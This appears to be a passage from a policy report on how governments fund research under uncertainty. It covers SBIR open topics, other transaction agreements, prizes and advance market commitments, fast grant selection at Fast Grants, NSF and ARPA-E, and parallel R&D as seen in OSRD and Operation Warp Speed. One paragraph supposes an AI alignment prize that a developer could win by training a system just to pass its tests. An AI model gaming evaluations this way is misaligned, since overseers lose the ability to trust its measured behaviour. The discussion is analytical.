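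The Air Force is now moving to this compromise. The Open competitions impressed Congress so much that in 2022 it told every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR programme to run at least one a year. The whole SBIR programme later lapsed for more than six months, until the president signed a law restoring it in April 2026, according to *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026). AFWERX, the office that runs the Air Force's programme, announced in its *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026) that it would offer fewer open topics and switch to "focused" ones, which allow several kinds of solution to a specific capability gap.

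AFWERX also plans to shift towards Phase 2 and larger awards, to get technology into use. The evidence for this shift is weaker. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning a Phase 2 award, although they think the prospect of one may be part of why investors value Phase 1. If most of the benefit comes from making small first awards to many firms, a programme with fewer and larger awards could lose some of it.

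### Agreements that leave room for the solution

An agency that describes a problem without prescribing a solution also needs a contract that does not require it to specify the product. The US military mainly uses other transaction agreements for this. Most standard purchasing rules do not apply to them, so officials and a company can negotiate the terms from scratch, including who owns the intellectual property and how much the company must reveal about its costs.

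Under these agreements, officials and bidders can also write the statement of work together, exchanging drafts, and can change the plan later. In an ordinary competition, the rules restrict conversations between them while the call for proposals is open, so the buyer has to get the description right largely on its own. Officials on one project that used such an agreement reopened the competition to add a deliverable, which they said would have been harder under a standard contract.

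Congress first gave this power to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for breakthrough research, in 1989, and later extended it to the whole department. There are versions for research, for prototypes and for production. To use one for a prototype, officials must meet at least one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
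- Government and industry share the cost in a specified way.
- A senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that does not normally do business with the government. The agreements are meant to attract such companies, which often dislike the special accounting systems that defence contracts require.

Spending on prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). About 94 per cent of the money between 2021 and 2024 went to agreements with significant participation by nontraditional companies, but the department does not know how much of it reached those companies. In most of the weapon projects GAO examined, a traditional contractor was in charge and the nontraditional companies were subcontractors.

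These agreements can be awarded quickly. Officials took between 27 days and eight months to award those for COVID-19 vaccines, and about one month to 16 months for the weapon projects. Officials on one project saved more than three months by hearing proposals in person instead of reading long written ones. But according to the Pentagon's guide, it is a myth that these agreements are always faster, because every term is open to negotiation and negotiating takes time.

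GAO looked at how 18 weapon systems that began this way would reach production. Ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts. Two planned to use a special power to move from prototype to production without another competition, two expected to deliver everything through further prototype agreements, and four had not decided. GAO chose all 18 from Army missiles, air defence and artillery and from military space systems, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

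Officials wanted standard contracts because these give them more information about costs and let the government end the work unilaterally. Other transaction agreements sometimes let the contractor leave too, which is a more serious risk for a weapon that troops depend on than for an experiment. The switch does not mean that the flexible agreements failed. Most of the ten needed more development and testing before production, and officials generally reported few problems in changing over.

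One of the systems that switched was an air-defence vehicle on the urgent pathway. The Army awarded three prototype agreements in 2018 and 2019, fielded the first vehicles in 2021, and bought the rest under a standard contract. It matched the terms to the stage of the work, keeping them loose while engineers were still settling the design and tightening them once it knew what it was buying.

How often this works is unclear. The department spent $56.3 billion on prototype agreements in four years but cannot tell how many of them led to production. It reported 48 standard production contracts that had followed from prototypes, but GAO found that only seven fit that description. Officials also told GAO that a well-written agreement cannot make up for a badly planned purchase. For example, the Army cancelled a long-range howitzer after its turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing,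 a problem that a different type of contract would not have fixed.

### Commercial solutions openings

The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to buy from technology companies, built a purchasing process called the commercial solutions opening around these agreements. The unit publishes a problem and asks companies how they would solve it. Reviewers choose among the proposals, and the winners usually get an agreement to build a prototype.

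The unit made 450 prototype awards between 2016 and 2023, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). By the unit's own count, 51 per cent of completed prototypes went into production. That is encouraging, since many prototypes never find a buyer, but the figure excludes unfinished projects and doesn't measure how much the military bought. In 2023 the unit concluded that its work had so far had a limited effect, partly because the Pentagon struggles to buy new technology in quantity. When GAO reported in February 2025, the unit had not yet set goals or measures for its new strategy of tackling the military's most critical needs.

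In December 2025, Congress widened the method, which the law had limited to "innovative" commercial products and services. The department can now use it to buy any commercial product or service, along with items that need no development, under the U.S. Code's *Authority to acquire innovative commercial products and commercial services*, which kept its old title. The amendment also removed a restriction on deals above $100 million, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

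Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) explains that a company that wins an open competition of this kind can now receive a production contract without competing again. Officials must still justify the award, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The chance of such a contract gives companies a reason to invest their own money in the prototype, so a small development award can lead to far more work than it funds.

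The problem statement in a commercial solutions opening can be very broad, but the proposed solution has to be something a company sells or has largely developed. The process therefore suits a buyer who does not know the market. A buyer looking for a discovery would do better with a research agreement, a type GAO left out of its review.

### Paying only for results

A prize pays a fixed sum to whoever achieves a stated result. The sum has to make up for the risk of failure as well as the cost of the work. If a project costs $20 million and has a one-in-five chance of winning, a company needs a prize of at least $100 million to break even on average, not counting the cost of borrowing. The more rivals the company expects, the lower its chance of winning and the larger the prize it needs.

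Developers also have to trust the funder. Once a company has spent its money on research, a government that is the only customer can refuse to pay more than the cost of making the product. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Before the company invests, the funder can solve it by making a promise that it cannot easily withdraw.

An advance market commitment is a promise of this kind. Funders agree to pay a stated price, or subsidize the price, for each unit of a product that meets a published standard and that customers want. A prize could reward a vaccine that goes unused, but under this arrangement the developer earns most of its reward from doses that countries order, so it has to consider manufacturing and demand too.

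The main test involved vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to get these vaccines to children in poor countries. Manufacturers that joined promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. The donors' fund paid them another $3.50 for each of the early doses.

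Each company's share of the fund depended on how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, so each could receive 15 per cent of the money, or $225 million. This covered the subsidy on about 64 million of each company's 300 million doses, and the company had to supply the rest at the lower price. The early subsidy was meant to repay the cost of expanding factories, and the price cap kept the vaccine affordable after the subsidy ran out.

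By 2020, more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. Kremer had been a leading advocate of the idea. Nobody can tell how many of those children would have been vaccinated without the commitment, because donors were also helping countries buy vaccines in other ways. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the companies would have accepted less money.

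The programme was also a poor test of whether such a promise can produce an invention. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and the improved versions that GSK and Pfizer supplied were already far along in development. The commitment mostly paid for factory capacity and low prices for a known or nearly known solution. It might have worked for a vaccine at an earlier stage, but it would have had to be much larger to cover the failures. Governments that ordered COVID-19 vaccines in advance took on part of the risk of failure by paying some companies before their trials had finished.

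The pneumococcal payment rule could work because health officials could write down what a good vaccine does, including which strains it must protect against. DARPA could offer prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and repair software flaws, because the organisers could check whether a flaw was gone. Howell and colleagues point out that a traditional competition needs a description of what a good solution does before work begins, whereas a direct contract can start out vague and change as people learn.

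A funder that cannot describe a solution well can still offer money for one, but each way of doing so has a serious fault. It might promise to pay for anything that an expert panel considers a solution. Developers then have to guess what the panel will think several years later, and the hold-up problem returns, because the funder can always decide that the work falls short. The funder might instead pay for results on a measure that usually correlates with success. Developers will then aim at the measure, and the funder will owe them the money even if the problem remains unsolved.

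Suppose a government offered $1 billion for a method of aligning AI systems more capable than their overseers. If it awarded the prize for good behaviour on a set of tests, a developer could win by training a system just to pass them. The government could add harder tests, but it would need to know which failures to look for, and researchers have yet to discover a large part of that. A bigger prize would attract more people and give them more reason to exploit the tests.

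Howell and colleagues also cite a theoretical comparison of prizes and contracts by Yeon-Koo Che, Elisabetta Iossa and Patrick Rey, who conclude that when information is imperfect, the right to a follow-on contract is a better incentive than cash, and that an unsolicited idea should earn its inventor the follow-on work. This helps a government that can recognise a useful product when it sees one, even if it could not have described it beforehand. A government that cannot recognise one has no sound basis for awarding the follow-on contract either, and is left with push funding.

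## Choosing projects in days or weeks

A funder that pays for research in advance has to choose among proposals before anyone has results. Most science agencies leave much of that choice to outside experts. Applicants write a long proposal with a detailed plan and budget, several experts read and score it, and a panel often meets to discuss it. The agency then ranks the proposals and funds them from the top until the money runs out.

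Peer review of proposals was originally much quicker. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) traces the American version to the Office of Naval Research in the 1940s. A manager there who received a proposal at the edge of his expertise would mail it to a colleague and follow up with a phone call. Political pressure later moved more of the decision from agency staff to reviewers. Defenders of the modern system say that it resists corruption and political influence, unlike an informal call to a colleague.

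A fast scheme can ask for a short application, let a few people decide without a panel, and settle the matter in one round. These shortcuts carry risks. A short application may hide a flaw that a specialist would have spotted in a full plan, so some of the money goes to weak work. Reviewers with little to read may rely on the applicant's reputation instead. A small team also knows fewer fields than a large panel, so it may not see the value of an unfamiliar idea.

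Ordinary peer review makes the same mistakes. Its critics have long complained of prestige bias, "old boy" networks and hostility to new ideas. Fast review should therefore be judged by how much worse it makes these mistakes, which depends on how good ordinary peer review is.

### How well ordinary review predicts results

The most detailed evidence comes from Li and Agha (2015), who studied nearly 30 years of NIH's standard research grants. Among proposals that won funding, those with a review score one standard deviation worse produced 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the National Academies' study of a US energy research agency, reports these figures. Li and Agha adjusted for each researcher's publications, past grants, career stage and institution, so the reviewers apparently learned something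 from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

However, Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the same grants and found that scores predicted results only among the very best-rated proposals. Goldstein and Kearney note in their review of this work that Lauer and colleagues (2015) found no link between scores and results at one NIH institute after adjusting for grant size.

These studies cover only grants that NIH funded, because rejected proposals usually leave no results to count. Reviewers might therefore be good at rejecting hopeless proposals but poor at ranking the rest. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. If it is true, a fast scheme could briefly check for hopeless proposals and skip the fine ranking without choosing much worse projects.

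Reviewers seem to be worst at judging new ideas. In a randomized study, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. Averaging scores makes this worse. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically rank proposals by average score, while novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A proposal that two reviewers love and one hates (5, 5 and 1) loses to one that all three consider quite good (4, 4 and 4). In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) study this question for NIH grant renewals, when reviewers can already see what a researcher did with the earlier money.

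Even if Li and Agha are right, a somewhat worse choice of projects may be acceptable if it allows work to start sooner. In an epidemic, a set of projects that produces 15 per cent less but starts eight months sooner would probably be better. On a problem that will take ten years to solve, eight months matters much less, and the funder is left with the worse projects for the whole ten years.

### Fast Grants

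The best-known attempt to make this trade was Fast Grants, a private scheme funded by donors. In March 2020 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that NIH was responding too slowly to COVID-19. According to Fortune (2023), researchers were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their existing federal grants to the new disease. Collison and Cowen set up Fast Grants in ten days with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu.

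Applicants filled in a form that took less than half an hour. The founders aimed to decide within 48 hours and deliver the money within a week. They decided on the first batch over the Easter weekend, according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. The scheme received 4,000 applications in its first week. One person spending ten minutes on each would need nearly 17 working weeks, so anyone who copies the design needs many reviewers, very brief readings or both.

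The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reports that 32 per cent of respondents said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and another 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without it. The founders do not give the number of respondents alongside these figures.

The survey's main weakness is that the founders asked only the winners, and more responses would not fix that. Scientists who have received money from a donor have good reasons to praise the grant, especially if the donor might fund them again. If the two groups of answers do not overlap, 96 per cent of respondents said the grant sped up their work by months or made the whole project possible, which is suspiciously high for any funding programme. Even a candid scientist would have to guess what would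 have happened without the grant. Money for COVID-19 research grew quickly during 2020, and some of the 64 per cent might have found another funder by the summer.

Rejected applicants could have provided a better test of Fast Grants' effect than the survey did. Howell and colleagues estimated the effect of an Air Force award using firms that narrowly missed it, and Fast Grants had thousands of unsuccessful applicants. If most of those who narrowly missed a grant did the same work anyway, the grants achieved less than the survey suggests, but if most gave up, the founders have a stronger case than the one they made.

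Individual projects are more persuasive than the percentages. Yale scientists used a Fast Grant for SalivaDirect, a saliva test for COVID-19, after they couldn't get money quickly enough from their own School of Public Health, even though Yale has an endowment of more than $30 billion. A longer review seems unlikely to have improved that decision. But the Fast Grants founders chose this example knowing how it had turned out, and a fair count would include the grants that led nowhere.

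A government could copy the short form more easily than the one-week payment. After the scientific review, NIH staff check for conflicts of interest, overlap with other grants and compliance with the rules on human participants. A public agency that chose projects in 48 hours would still have to do most of these checks before paying, or get permission to do them afterwards.

### Small awards at the National Science Foundation

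The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most fields of science outside medicine, has offered quick grants for years. RAPID awards are for research that can't wait, such as collecting earthquake data before the rubble is cleared. EAGER awards are for early-stage, untested ideas. Applicants first discuss the idea with a programme officer, the NSF employee responsible for their field, and NSF staff usually review the proposal themselves.

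The awards are small. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the limit for RAPID awards, which last up to one year, from $200,000 to $300,000. It also raised the limit for EAGER awards, which last up to two years, from $300,000 to $400,000. Both limits include university overheads. They were still in force in August 2026, but *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that NSF has proposed replacing the whole guide.

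The same notice made the review of ordinary NSF grants a little more like that of the quick ones. A full proposal now needs at least two reviewers, and NSF staff can be among them. The notice is unclear about whether staff can provide both required reviews. Its explanation allows them to provide one, but the wording of the rule itself seems to allow both.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, credits NSF's quick awards with helping the agency respond to COVID-19 in 2020 faster than NIH did. Evidence about the quality of research funded this way comes from an earlier NSF scheme, Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which also let staff fund ideas without the normal outside review. Its evaluators used citations, a survey and interviews with experts, and called it "highly successful" at supporting research with transformative results.

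They also found that NSF staff hardly used it. The Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for changes in how governments fund research, reports that these grants took up about 0.6 per cent of NSF's operating budget, although the rules allowed 5 per cent.

Perhaps officers feared blame for the failure of a project that no panel had approved, or found that a small grant took nearly as much of their time as a big one. Whatever the reason, permission to move quickly did not make them do it. The Defense Science Board expected that permission alone would also fail to speed up Pentagon officials whom the department rewards for following procedure.

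The low use also makes the good results harder to interpret. Officers who make very few such grants presumably save them for the ideas they like best. If they had spent the full 5 per cent, they would have had to fund ideas they liked less, and the average grant might have been worse.

### Programme directors who can overrule reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, gives its staff much more power. Congress modelled it on DARPA and first funded it in 2009. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three years at a time, so they have little career reason to avoid risky projects.

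A director first designs a programme around technical targets. Researchers respond with concept papers, brief summaries of their ideas, and the agency has outside experts review them. It encourages about one applicant in five to write a full proposal. A new set of experts scores the full proposals from 1 to 5 and comments on them, and the applicants may reply. The director reads all of this and recommends which projects to fund. The head of the agency formally decides but almost always follows the recommendation. About 5 per cent of concept papers end in an award.

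ARPA-E uses two rounds of outside review, so it doesn't select projects in days. Staged selection can be quick, as it was when NIH chose COVID-19 tests to support, but ARPA-E is mainly useful here as evidence about who should decide. A funder could save more time by giving its directors the same power to choose projects and dropping the outside reviewers. Its directors would then lack the reviews that ARPA-E's directors had, so ARPA-E's results might not apply to them.

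Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records on 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015 to see how far directors departed from the scores. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won on average score alone. If a director funded nine projects, any of them ranked below ninth counted as "promoted".

Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent were promoted. The share would have been nearer 69 per cent if the scores had not affected the decisions, so the directors gave them some weight, but not much. They tended to fund proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, and low scores from other reviewers did not seem to deter them. They also favoured proposals that reviewers had described as creative over others with the same average score.

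Directors do not seem to have favored well-known teams. Reviewers scored each team's qualifications separately, and those scores had little or no relationship to which teams won. But outsiders could still be at a disadvantage before anyone scores a proposal, because ARPA-E recruits its directors mainly by word of mouth, and directors encourage people in their field to apply.

The table compares promoted projects with the rest, after adjusting for programme, award size and type of organisation. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

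| Result by early 2016 | All projects | Difference for promoted projects | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Private funding, a new company or another sign of market interest | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 points | −10 to +18 |

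Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the directors' choices involved no significant sacrifice in short-term performance. The evidence for this is weak, because the ranges include the possibility that promoted projects were 20 percentage points less likely to produce a publication. That would be a serious loss, and a study of this size could easily have missed it. When they defined promotion by a proposal's lowest score, promoted projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but this was one of 15 comparisons and could be due to chance.

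The study also cannot show what ARPA-E gave up, because each promoted project displaced a proposal with a better score, and the agency never funded those proposals. There are at least two possible explanations for the similar performance of the funded projects. The directors may have good judgement and have picked the best of the low-scoring proposals, or the scores may contain so little information that almost any choice would have done as well. If the second explanation is right, a funder could save a lot of money by dropping the reviews, but it would have no particular reason to trust its directors.

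Research on hiring gives some reason for caution about the first explanation. Hoffman and colleagues (2015) found that when managers hired people despite low test scores, those employees stayed for less time than people who had scored higher. Choosing a research project is a very different task, but those managers presumably trusted their judgement too. Kearney is also an investor at a firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies.

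### Correcting a quick choice later

A funder can risk choosing more bad projects if it stops them early. ARPA-E is set up to do this. Directors meet each team at least every quarter and rate its progress green, yellow or red. They can then change the technical milestones, the budget or the end date, or close the project.

They often change projects. The National Academies found that at least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and consider this an underestimate because the database did not record changes within a milestone. On average, projects ran half a year longer than planned and received an extra $0.2 million, on awards that averaged $2.3 million.

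Directors rarely end a project early. The same assessment reports 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, or about 6 per cent. Elsewhere it gives the number of completed projects as 234, which would raise the share to nearly 11 per cent if the 25 belong to that smaller group. A few years earlier, Physics Today reported that ARPA-E had terminated 18 of the 362 projects it had funded, or about 5 per cent.

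This is surprisingly few for an agency that Congress created to take risks. It may mean that the directors chose well, that they rescued struggling projects by adjusting them, or that they found it hard to give up on work they had picked. Two-thirds of the projects rated red in one quarter were still red in the next, and ARPA-E has no rule that closes a project after a set number of bad quarters. Such a rule would sometimes close a good project because its leader had been ill, but without one the agency depends on directors to admit their own mistakes. Turnover may help a little, because 70 per cent of projects changed director at least once. The National Academies found no sign that these changes did harm.

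*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that changes to projects were more sensitive to poor performance than to strong performance, which suggests that the directors respond when a project is going badly. Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This is consistent with directors cutting the weaker projects, although a cut can also disrupt a project that was going well.

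NSF's small awards need less of this supervision. A RAPID award ends after a year unless someone decides to fund more work, so a bad choice costs at most $300,000 and nobody has to cancel it. A funder that must choose quickly and doubts it would cancel bad projects would do better with many small awards than with a few large ones.

### Quick choices without a success test

None of these studies measures whether quick selection finds answers to problems with no known solution. The researchers counted citations, patents and investment, and the founders of Fast Grants asked grantees for their impressions. A project can do well on all of these measures without bringing the problem any closer to a solution.

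ARPA-E's programmes come closest, but they usually start with a test for success. In 2010 the agency asked for electric-car batteries that could store at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. Nobody had such a battery, but anyone with the right equipment could check whether a new one met the target. The director could therefore fund new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium as candidate solutions, like the candidate vaccines for COVID-19, and judge them all against the same target.

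Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney think the ARPA model as a whole suits research with a practical mission on technologies at the bottom of an S-curve, the stage before progress speeds up. A director at that stage may be wrong about which technology will take off, but measurements will eventually show the mistake.

Without a target to measure results against, a director who overrules the reviewers may never find out who was right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has this problem when it chooses alignment research in its grant rounds, and would have it however long it took to choose. A funder could randomly assign proposals to a quick or a slow review, then compare the projects selected under each. That would be a better study than any of those above, but someone would still have to judge which projects had helped.

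## Backing several approaches at once

A funder that cannot tell which proposal will work can pay for several and wait for the results, though most of the projects may turn out to be useless. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) built a mathematical model of when this is worth the money. He was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. He concluded that the case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

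The 1961 paper illustrates this with the development of a fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) works through the example again in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor, with a 40 per cent chance that it is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. A poor one can still become a usable aircraft, but this takes $100 million and 50 months. The table gives the average results of several strategies, some of them calculated for this report from the same assumptions.

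| Strategy | Expected total cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Five at once | $104 million | 42 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

In Nelson's aircraft example, building two prototypes costs less on average than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60 to 36 per cent, which saves $12 million on average. A third costs slightly more than it saves, but it is worth building once the value of earlier delivery is included. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to have the aircraft a month sooner, which makes three the best number. At $5 million a month, it is five.

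Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option in the last row, which is to build one prototype and start another only if the first is poor. This is the cheapest and slowest strategy in the table. Compared with building three at once, it saves about $10 million and takes 19 months longer, so it is the better choice if a month's delay costs less than roughly half a million dollars. Funders should often try one approach at a time when they can wait, and run parallel projects mainly when they are in a hurry.

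### How many approaches to back

The fighter example is kind to the funder in one respect, because even a poor design eventually flies. On a harder problem, an approach may achieve nothing at all. Suppose that each of n approaches succeeds with probability p, and that they are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chances of the others. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

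1 − (1 − p)^n

If each approach has an independent probability p of succeeding, the nth adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the overall chance of success, because it helps only if all the earlier ones fail. If p is 0.2, five approaches give a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and ten give 89 per cent. The fifth adds about 8 percentage points and the tenth less than 3.

A funder should keep adding approaches until the next one would cost more than the resulting improvement in the chance of success is worth. If each approach costs $20 million, that means backing 11 approaches for a solution worth $1 billion and 21 for one worth $10 billion. A solution worth ten times as much justifies only about twice as many approaches.

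The number of projects needed rises quickly as each one's chance of success falls. In Scherer's example, each project has a 5 per cent chance and the funder wants to be 95 per cent sure of a success, which takes about 60 projects. The cheapest way to spread them over six periods is to start 6 in the first, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. A somewhat different schedule costs little more, so a funder need not worry much about getting it exactly right.

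### Approaches that fail together

These calculations are too optimistic if the approaches depend on the same assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 40 per cent chance of being false, and that every approach fails if it is. For each approach to keep its overall 20 per cent chance of success, it must have a one in three chance when the assumption is true. The probability that at least one of n approaches succeeds is then 0.6 × (1 − (2/3)^n).

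| Number of approaches | Independent | Sharing one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 20 | 99% | just under 60% |

Adding more approaches that share the assumption cannot raise the chance of success above 60 per cent, because they all fail if the assumption is false. Five independent approaches have a better chance than twenty that share the assumption, and they cost a quarter as much.

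A funder that already backs five approaches that could all fail for the same reason, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, has a 52 per cent chance that at least one will work. A sixth of the same kind would add less than 3 points, while an independent approach with the same 20 per cent chance would add almost 10. Even an independent approach with a 10 per cent chance would add nearly 5. It can therefore make sense to fund a proposal that is half as likely to succeed as its rivals, as long as it would not fail for the same reason.

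Ranking proposals by their average score does nothing to ensure variety. If the reviewers all share an assumption, they will tend to give high scores to projects that rest on it, and the agency will fund projects that could all fail if the assumption is wrong. A programme director who can overrule the scores could prevent this, but one who shares the assumption could make it worse.

Letting researchers choose their own projects does not guarantee variety either. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin note in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that many of the strategies for solving a scientific problem are publicly known. Teams that have never spoken to each other may therefore pick the same one.

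In practice, a funder cannot know the exact chance that an assumption is false, but it can ask each team what would have to be true for its project to work, and look for answers that recur. It can also learn from failures. In the example above, if the first five approaches fail, the chance that their shared assumption is true falls from 60 per cent to about 16 per cent, and the funder should look for approaches that do not depend on it. This is a reason to start some projects later, even in an emergency. Scherer likewise finds that the case for working in sequence is stronger when early projects produce information that helps later ones.

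### The wartime research office

In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. The committee he set up had eight members and no precedent. A year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine. OSRD's annual spending grew from $6.2 million to $167.5 million in four years, according to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021). It spent $536 million in total, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices.

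Bush wanted projects that would help win the current war. He preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be ready in time. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the office turned such priorities into contracts. On the weapons side, civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field, then drafted a plan that specified a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. The medical side invited proposals from laboratories and had outside experts grade them.

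Review could take less than a week, and contractors almost always started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Contracts often lasted about six months, and both sides informally understood that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. They named a problem and required a final report, but left the method to the researchers. A team could therefore fail without breaking its contract, and OSRD could drop an approach by letting the contract run out.

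When nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. By May 1942, it had five possible ways to produce material for an atomic bomb. Three separated the useful form of uranium from the rest, and two made plutonium. The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before they had proved any of them, because they feared that Germany was working on a bomb too. Officials expected each method to cost about $100 million, according to Scherer, so the five together would cost nearly as much as OSRD spent on everything during the war. OSRD left the construction to the Army, and its own contracts for fission research came to only $19 million.

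Backing only the favourite would have been risky. In December 1941, experts thought gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge were the best methods of enriching uranium. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and officials cancelled its production plant eleven months later. Gaseous diffusion, combined with an electromagnetic method, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Poorer countries later came to prefer the centrifuge, so the idea was sound but could not meet the wartime deadline. In an emergency, p must therefore be the chance that an approach succeeds in time, not just the chance that it eventually works.

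The five methods produced the material in different ways, but they all depended on the belief that it would explode, which nobody demonstrated until July 1945. A sixth production method would not have reduced the risk that this belief was wrong.

OSRD backed two ways of making penicillin. Drug companies and a government laboratory tried to grow more of it from mould, while chemists tried to make it synthetically. Growing it from mould worked far better. The companies produced enough for about 40 patients a month in 1942 and about 650,000 by June 1945. The chemists struggled, and OSRD closed their programme, although their findings helped others develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

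Backing a rival approach can also reduce the chance that the first one succeeds, especially when private companies have to risk their own money. The formula leaves this out. During the penicillin work, companies were deciding whether to build large fermentation plants, which a cheap synthetic drug would have made worthless. Gross and Sampat cite a historian's account in which fear of this slowed investment. A funder can reduce the problem by paying for the plants itself.

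The malaria programme tried far more candidates. Japan had cut off most of the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment, so researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One of them, chloroquine, became an extremely important drug, but only after the war. Atabrine was the drug that protected the troops. It was already on sale before the war, but soldiers disliked its side effects. Researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944. Testing an old candidate properly was more useful on that deadline than finding a new one.

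OSRD used parallel projects for some problems, but it concentrated radar research in one laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which grew to nearly 4,000 people. When somebody suggested dividing the work among several universities, officials refused because the parts of a radar system depend on each other. The basic science was also well understood, and Britain had supplied the crucial component, a device that generates powerful microwaves. The laboratory mostly had to improve something that worked, and it learned from each version how to build the next.

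Gross and Sampat warn that much of this history comes from people who ran the office and had views about science policy to promote. In a later paper, *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (2025), they give a less flattering account of its medical research, calling the wartime results mixed, but find that the subjects it funded grew unusually fast afterwards. Decades later, publications were still about 60 per cent higher in new subjects and just under 20 per cent higher in established ones, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat also trace high-technology industry clusters to OSRD's spending, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

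These studies compare subjects or places that OSRD funded with others. OSRD presumably chose promising ones, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. But if the funding caused even half of it, projects that came too late for the war still had considerable value. This is a reason to count what people learn from a failed approach, which the simple formula leaves out.

### Operation Warp Speed

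The American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020. Its planners modelled it on the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the atomic bomb. They chose two candidates from each of three main types of vaccine. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making a protein found on the virus. A viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to deliver the gene for that protein, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself.

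| Type | Developer | Main US commitment by August 2020 | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion | Authorised December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | About $2.5 billion | Authorised December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | About $1.5 billion | Authorised February 2021, later restricted |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised |
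| Protein | Novavax | $1.6 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

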